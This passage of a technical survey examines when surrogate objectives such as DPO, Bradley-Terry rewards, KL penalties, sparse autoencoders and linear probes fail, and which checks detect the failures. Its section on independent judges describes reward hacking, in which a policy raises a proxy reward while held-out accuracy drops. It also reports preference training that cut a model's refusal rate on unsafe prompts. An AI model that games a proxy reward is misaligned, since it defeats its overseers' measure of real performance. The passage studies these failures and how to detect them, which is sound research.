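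Mohri and Zhong's proof uses only one pair of responses. Suppose annotators always prefer B to A, and no scorer in the class can separate the two by more than 0.01. The best scorer puts B ahead by 0.01 and has a logistic loss of 0.688. A scorer that gives both responses zero has a loss of 0.693. Mohri and Zhong count this tie as an error, but even if they didn't, a scorer that puts A very slightly ahead would be wrong and have almost the same loss. A scorer can therefore get every comparison wrong with a loss only about 0.005 higher than that of the best scorer, which gets every one right. This difference shrinks towards zero as the pair becomes harder to separate.

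The paper's abstract overstates this by claiming that reducing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Every misranked comparison has a loss of at least log 2 (0.693), so an average loss of 0.01 means at most 1.4% of comparisons are wrong. The theorem applies where even the best scorer in the class has a high loss.

It is also a worst case over distributions, because the whole dataset consists of that one pair. If such pairs make up 2% of a dataset, misranking all of them adds at most two percentage points to the error. Near-identical responses are often about equally good, so misranking them may do no harm. An exception is a pair of programs that differ by one character, only one of which runs.

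The theorem also requires a single limit on the separation that holds for every scorer in the class. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy this because they are continuous, but the fact that each network is continuous does not imply that they all share a limit. Multiplying a network's output scores by 1,000 increases a separation of 0.001 to 1. The theorem assumes that some scorer ranks the pair correctly, so the two assumptions contradict each other for a network that can scale its outputs freely. Mohri and Zhong prove that the guarantee still holds for a finite set of consistently labelled pairs, provided that the network can rank them all correctly and scale its outputs.

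A limit on separating preference pairs is more plausible for actual fine-tuning, which can change the weights only by a limited amount. In a test with low-rank adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO separated only 58.0% of test pairs by a target margin. Training more weights or training for longer should raise the limit, but neither ensures that the extra separation is in the right direction.

### Margins

As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong propose subtracting a margin γ from the score difference inside the loss, so that the loss stays substantial for a correct ranking until its lead exceeds γ. Their method, SA-DPO, makes the margin larger for responses that differ more in meaning.

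Requiring every scorer to separate every pair by at least γ would give a real guarantee. But a continuous network whose preference between two responses changes with the prompt must score them equally somewhere, as Mohri and Zhong point out, so it can't meet this requirement. The guarantee for the softer margin loss has an extra term for pairs that the class can't separate by γ. For the pair with a maximum separation of 0.01, a margin of 1 makes this term 0.994, so the guarantee is still vacuous.

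SA-DPO nevertheless did well in experiments. With Llama-3-8B, it correctly ranked 70.0% of the test pairs that were hardest to tell apart, compared with 59.0% for DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, its responses beat DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons judged by the model PairRM. The improvement is modest, and its cause is uncertain. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, which Mohri and Zhong attribute to SA-DPO relaxing the margin for similar responses. But ordinary DPO already has a margin of zero, so a relaxed margin cannot explain the difference.

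### Does DPO need a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose another condition. They state that DPO and two-stage training are equivalent if and only if the KL-optimal policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly. For example, with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.2, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the worse one by e², or about 7.4. If the reference policy makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, the KL-optimal policy still makes it 13.5 times as likely.

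The "only if" part is wrong for the problem that DPO's derivation addresses. With Bradley-Terry preferences and an unrestricted policy, DPO's loss is also lowest when the worse response is 13.5 times as likely as the better one, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. The proof assumes that the labels for a pair always favor the same response. Under that assumption, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two responses, whether or not the condition holds.

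However, many datasets label each pair only once, and the loss on a single label has no minimum because it keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows. DPO can then move past the KL-optimal policy from any starting point, unless training stops early or similar pairs with opposite labels limit the gap. A larger network may make this worse because it can fit each label separately. Reward models have the same problem in the first stage of two-stage training.

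Yang and colleagues report that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. For these pairs, the ideal policy would still favour the rejected response, which is a limitation of two-stage training as much as of DPO. The share is close to half because the reward shifted the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities by only 0.2 on average, while that log-ratio had a standard deviation of 46.7 under the reference policy.

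One of their experiments supports the practical point that DPO works worse from a bad starting model. They first fine-tuned Llama on the rejected responses from 20 to 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 15.5 to 17.2%, compared with 24.3 to 27.6% for a version of DPO with an added margin. They did not include two-stage training in the comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have done better.

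### Preferred responses that lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Suppose the preferred response drops from 10% to 1% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.01%. The preferred response goes from equally likely to 100 times as likely as the rejected one, but the total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 99%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall dramatically after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

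Such a fall can be correct. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 reduces the share of responses with reward 1 from 9% to 0.04%, because responses with reward 2 are better. Responses with reward 1 would still usually beat those with reward 0 in a comparison. A fall can also correct a probability that had risen too far. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes a response more likely when its true win rate is higher than the one the model implies, and less likely when it is lower.

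Viano and colleagues point out that a preference label doesn't show whether both responses are good and should become more likely, or both are bad and should become less likely. They add ratings of how much better the preferred response is, which improves the theoretical learning rate when the ratings are accurate. But these ratings still don't show whether both responses are good.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the effect can be harmful even with a single prompt and one-token responses. When they trained the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

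They trace this to the way a model scores tokens. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's final activation vector. DPO moves the activation vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and one axis measures how negative a word is, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so training moves the activation vector down this axis. For each unit it moves, the score of "Never" falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 1, and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most.

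DPO is derived from a KL penalty, but its loss contains the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities only for the two responses in each comparison, so a third response can become more likely without directly increasing the loss. The theory avoids this problem by requiring comparisons that connect all the responses. In this example, nobody compared "Yes" with any other response, so the data do not determine its probability, which depends on the path that training takes.

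The same effect undermined training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's activations were for the two responses in each comparison. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented this drop more effectively than adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

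A larger network seems to offer little protection. Razin and colleagues found the effect in models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, all of which could easily represent the right answer to a single prompt. The largest drop in the examples they report was in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% after the model was trained to prefer it to "No". This did little harm, because the tokens that gained probability were variants such as "yes".

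## Which checks reveal a failed condition, and what does each miss?

When DPO lowers the probability of a preferred response, researchers can see the drop by measuring that probability. Most failed conditions are harder to detect because the surrogate can keep improving anyway. Researchers look for them with six kinds of check, each of which can pass even when the condition is false. They measure the condition itself, plant a known truth and test whether the method recovers it, compare with a random baseline, repeat the training, intervene on the network, or have an independent judge score the results as optimisation increases.

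### Measuring the condition

Nelson and colleagues measured how alike an SAE's atoms are, and Xing measured how far votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model. A clear failure in such a test means the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but it doesn't show that the method does harm. A pass preserves the guarantee only if the theorem's other conditions also hold, and only for data like the sample. The main danger is a pass that occurs because there was too little data to detect a failure.

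Take the earlier example in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C each 70% of the time, although Bradley-Terry requires 84.5% for the last pair. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the violation with a 5% false-alarm rate. If they already knew the first two rates exactly, the number of judgments of A against C would be

n = ((1.96·√(0.845·0.155) + 0.84·√(0.7·0.3)) / 0.145)² ≈ 57.

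Testing Bradley-Terry in practice requires estimating all three rates. One test adds the log-odds of A over B to those of B over C and subtracts those of A over C. The result should be zero under Bradley-Terry, but it is 0.85 here, where all three rates are 70%. With n judgments of each pair, each estimated log-odds has a variance of about 4.76/n, so the combination has a variance of about 14.3/n. For the same error rates as before, 0.85 has to be 2.8 standard deviations, which takes about 155 judgments of each pair, or 465 in total. If each judgment comes from a different person, a violation may result solely from pooling people who choose differently.

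Real preference data rarely look like this. The public dataset *MultiPref* has four annotations for each comparison, but *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of them to simulate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which most comparisons have a single labeller.

With one judgment per pair, a triple of responses shows only whether the judgments form a cycle, and Bradley-Terry predicts some cycles too. Pooling thousands of triples doesn't solve the problem. If A beat B, B beat C and A beat C 70% of the time each in every triple, the win rates would violate Bradley-Terry, and 21% of the triples would be cyclic. But 21% would also be cyclic if every triple followed Bradley-Terry, with win rates of 62%, 62% and 73%. The judgments don't show which response in each triple is A, so researchers can compare only the cycle rates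 unless they make assumptions about how scores depend on the text. Only a rate above 25%, the maximum under Bradley-Terry, would rule the model out. A dataset with just two responses per prompt has no triples, and Bradley-Terry can fit any win rate exactly.

The test in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) has the same limit. It fits the model to half the judgments of each pair and uses the other half to estimate the squared gap between the true and fitted win rates. An unbiased estimate of a squared rate needs at least two judgments, so the test excludes any pair with only one in the second half. But small gaps add up over many pairs. If annotators compare every item with every other, the smallest average gap the test can detect shrinks roughly as 1/√(nk), for n items and k judgments per pair. A large set of items therefore needs far fewer judgments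 per pair than a single triple.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena. For small groups of language models, about 10% of random splits of the data gave a result above the rejection threshold, compared with about 60% for 21 models. The better fit for small groups may partly reflect the test's lower power with fewer models. The poor fit for 21 models is also ambiguous. The analysis kept track of which answer appeared first, so a bias towards the first answer would count as a violation even if voters ranked the models consistently.

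Toyoda's test, which is meant to confirm a consistent ranking, can need even more data. By a rough calculation, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C each 55% of the time, the test needs about 420 judgments per pair for a 50% chance of confirming the ranking.

### Rewards too rare to sample

Measuring the tails of a reward by sampling has a similar limit. If an event never occurs in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the 30,000 random strings that Kwa and colleagues scored, this upper bound is one in 10,000. A sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing an event that occurs once in 30,000 strings, and a 97% chance of missing one that occurs once in a million.

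Optimisation can reach responses much rarer than a sample of 30,000 would reveal. Restricting the reference policy to a group of responses with total probability q gives a KL divergence of log(1/q), which is 10.3 nats for one in 30,000 and 13.8 for one in a million. In the PPO run by Wang and colleagues, the gold reward peaked at 27 nats, enough to confine a policy to a group with a probability of about one in 500 billion. Ruling out a group that rare by sampling would take about 1.6 trillion responses. A policy at 27 nats may not be using such responses, since harmless changes in wording also increase the KL, but a clean sample of 30,000 doesn't rule them out.

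A direct search for high rewards can find ones that sampling misses, and it is practical to run. On one H100 graphics processor, Kwa and colleagues needed about five hours for their samples and plots and eight for the search. But if a search finds no high rewards, they may still exist, because the search may have been poor.

Extrapolating from a small sample can also help forecast rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output, which is informative even if no harmful output appears. They transform each probability p into −log(−log p). Among the highest transformed values, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast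 the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

This forecast would be less reliable for rewards under optimisation, because it assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution, while training changes the distribution of responses. It also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the sample, but a check for heavy tails is meant to establish that shape.

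### Planting a known truth

Researchers can also test a method on synthetic data for which they know the right answer, as Korznikov and colleagues did with planted features. If a method fails on data that satisfy its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on real activations. Success shows that the method can work, but not that real networks resemble the synthetic data. For example, Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but unstable on a language model.

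Planted features can test the metrics as well as the method. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, including correlated features and hierarchies. In its experiments, stronger correlations raised explained variance but slightly lowered a measure of how well SAEs detected the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether popular benchmarks track SAE quality.

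A related method, called model recovery, tests whether a comparison can identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (NeurIPS 2025) applied it to 20 vision networks in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. For each network, they fitted a matrix W that transforms its representation of every picture, so that the dot products of the transformed vectors predict which two pictures people find most alike. After fitting, several networks predicted the judgments almost as well as human disagreement allows, and no single network was significantly better than all the others.

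Avitan and Golan then repeated the test with each fitted network in place of the people. They sampled synthetic judgments from the network, with as much random variation as human answers have, and fitted all 20 networks to those judgments from scratch. The network that had produced the data should predict new judgments best. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgments, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. Adding ten more candidate networks lowered the highest rate to about 70%.

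The flexible fit causes this by removing differences between the networks. Suppose two networks represent pictures by size and by whether they show an animal. One gives both properties equal weight, while the other makes size ten times as strong. Before fitting, the networks produce very different similarities between pictures. But the second network's W can divide size by ten, and then both networks make identical predictions. In general, if an invertible linear transformation turns one network's representation into another's, comparing their best fits cannot distinguish them, however much data is used.

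Real networks differ in other ways, so some differences remain after the fit, but they may be small. A rival can even fit the data generated from a network better than that network does. The fitting method penalises W for departing from a simple rescaling, so if a network needed a large transformation to match people, the fit has to recover that transformation from noisy judgments, while a rival that started closer needs a smaller one. This may explain why networks were harder to identify when the original fit had changed their representations more. Networks whose fitted representations used more dimensions were also harder to identify. The number of parameters doesn't seem to be the explanation, because giving every network the same 500 input dimensions didn't make them easier to identify.

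Less flexible fits identified the networks more reliably but predicted human judgments less well. The study concerns vision models, but a linear probe is also a flexible linear fit. Similar probe accuracy in two networks is therefore weak evidence that they represent a property in the same way. Model recovery is also easier than real research, because the right network is always among the candidates.

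### Random baselines and repeated training

A random baseline shows how much of a result a method would produce if the network, or part of the method, had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a version of BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found "responses" to photographs in a dead salmon.

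If a trained network scores no better than a random one, the score is poor evidence that the network learned anything in particular, though it may still have done so. Beating the baseline shows that training made a difference, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls "a low bar". Researchers can run more specific tests by randomising only part of the network, such as resetting one block of layers to see whether the result depends on what that block learned. The comparison misleads if the baseline is less constrained than its name suggests, as with the soft-frozen SAEs, whose atoms could still move a long way.

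Repeating the training tests whether the data and method determine the answer. If two runs disagree by more than a harmless difference, such as a reordering of the atoms, the data and method don't determine it. This check misses errors that every run makes. For example, when merging "animal" with "dog" lowers an SAE's loss, every well-trained SAE should merge them.

The loss for a linear probe with a ridge penalty has a single minimum, so every run that converges returns the same probe. Changing the random seed therefore tests nothing, and researchers have to draw a new training sample instead. Even a new sample won't reveal a confound that every sample shares, such as truth always coinciding with what the model is supposed to say.

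### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

If changing a direction changes the output, the network can respond to that direction, but it may do so through a route it doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a toy example by Makelov and colleagues. A network turns its input x into the state (x, 0, x), then outputs the third number plus twice the second. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first number varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

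If the researcher replaces the component of the x = 0 state along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from the x = 1 state, the state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the researcher replaced the whole state. But the direction doesn't include the third number. The intervention works by using the first number's variation to activate the second.

Choosing the direction for its effect makes this worse. The most effective direction in the example changes the output 2.1 times as much as replacing the whole state does. An effect larger than that of replacing the whole state is therefore a warning sign, though it could also occur because other parts of the state counteract the direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues validated in a language model also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

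Another warning sign is a state that the network never produces by itself, such as one in which the second number isn't zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly. To identify the harmful cases, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies a pretrained model by adding pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. The researchers then know when an intervention has succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

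If removing a direction has no effect, the result is also ambiguous. The network may not use that direction, or another pathway may have compensated for its removal.

### An independent judge

Increasing optimisation while tracking a score that training doesn't use is the check that comes closest to measuring the target. A fall in that score is direct evidence of harm if the score is sound. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions raised its proxy reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After all 476 training steps, accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Regular accuracy checks could have allowed the run to be stopped early.

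The KL divergence gave little warning in that run, because the logged value at step 45 was only 0.007. If that were the KL for whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy to about six percentage points. The log therefore probably shows an average per token, and a developer who copied a KL limit from another project could easily compare a per-token value with a whole-response one.

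Passing a check is evidence only for the amount of optimisation tested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) had reward models pick the best of up to 405 responses and scored the picks with a separate reward model. Of the three models compared, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the separate model gave those picks the lowest. The KL of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5 nats for 405 responses, and reaching 27 nats would take more than a trillion responses per prompt. A reward model can therefore pass this test and still fail in reinforcement learning, where the KL can be larger. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) monitors reinforcement learning itself, scoring 10% of the training samples with its gold reward.

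The judge also has to make different mistakes from the proxy. If both overrate confident answers, both scores will rise as the policy becomes overconfident. Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with answers from 100 people for each question. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about

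9 / (1 + 8·0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The figure was 2.0 on a test of preferences between responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds stronger correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A strong judge from the proxy's own family may therefore miss the errors that matter most. Human judgments and programs that check answers are safer, where developers can get them.

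### Combining the checks

Barez and colleagues combine several of these checks in a protocol for interpretability research. Researchers define the behaviour they want to explain, choose baselines such as random directions and individual neurons, and run the method with different seeds and settings. They then assess whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the components it names are necessary and sufficient, and whether it helps people predict or fix the model. They report all the results, including failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives such as a random network.

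Such protocols still leave choices that can change the result. One of Barez and colleagues' measures for SAEs is the share of a model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.5 with the reconstruction. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 94% of the lost performance. If the baseline instead replaces them with their averages, and this raises the loss to 5, the same SAE recovers only 75%. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that the full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

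Neither protocol covers reward models or KL penalties. The table matches the main conditions of all four surrogates to the most direct available check.

| Surrogate | Condition | Most direct check | Cost | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Activations are sparse sums of dictionary directions | Plant features in realistic data, then compare repeated training runs on real activations | Several SAE training runs | Whether real features resemble the planted ones |
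| L1 norm | Few directions are active at once, and they are not too alike | Count active atoms and measure cosines among those active together | One pass over a sample | The true dictionary, if the SAE learned a wrong one |
| Linear probe | The log-odds are linear in the activations | Compare with a more flexible probe on held-out data, using control tasks for both | Low | Inputs unlike the sample |
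| Linear probe | Later inputs resemble the training inputs | Test on labelled inputs from the setting where the probe will run | Labels, which may not exist for deception | Situations nobody has recorded |
| Linear probe | The network uses the property | Swap activations along the direction and compare with swapping the whole state | A few extra model runs per example | Backup pathways and unnatural routes |
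| Bradley-Terry reward | One score and logistic noise explain the choices | Collect repeated judgments of all three pairs in a triple | About 465 judgments for the violation above | Other prompts, and whether pooling caused the violation |
| Bradley-Terry reward | The reward model can express the score | Compare predicted and observed win rates on repeatedly judged pairs, then try a larger model | Repeated judgments and another training run | Responses unlike those compared |
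| KL penalty | Large reward errors are rare under the reference policy | Search for plausible responses with high rewards and have people judge them | Hours of computing, plus people's time | Errors that the search misses |
| KL penalty | Training applies the theorem's penalty | Compare the program's average gradient with the exact one on a toy policy | Minutes | Clipping, delays and long responses |

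The gradient check is a sensible place to start because it takes little compute and gives a clear result. A policy with only two possible responses is enough to detect a program that puts k1 in the loss. There is no equally direct check for sparsity.
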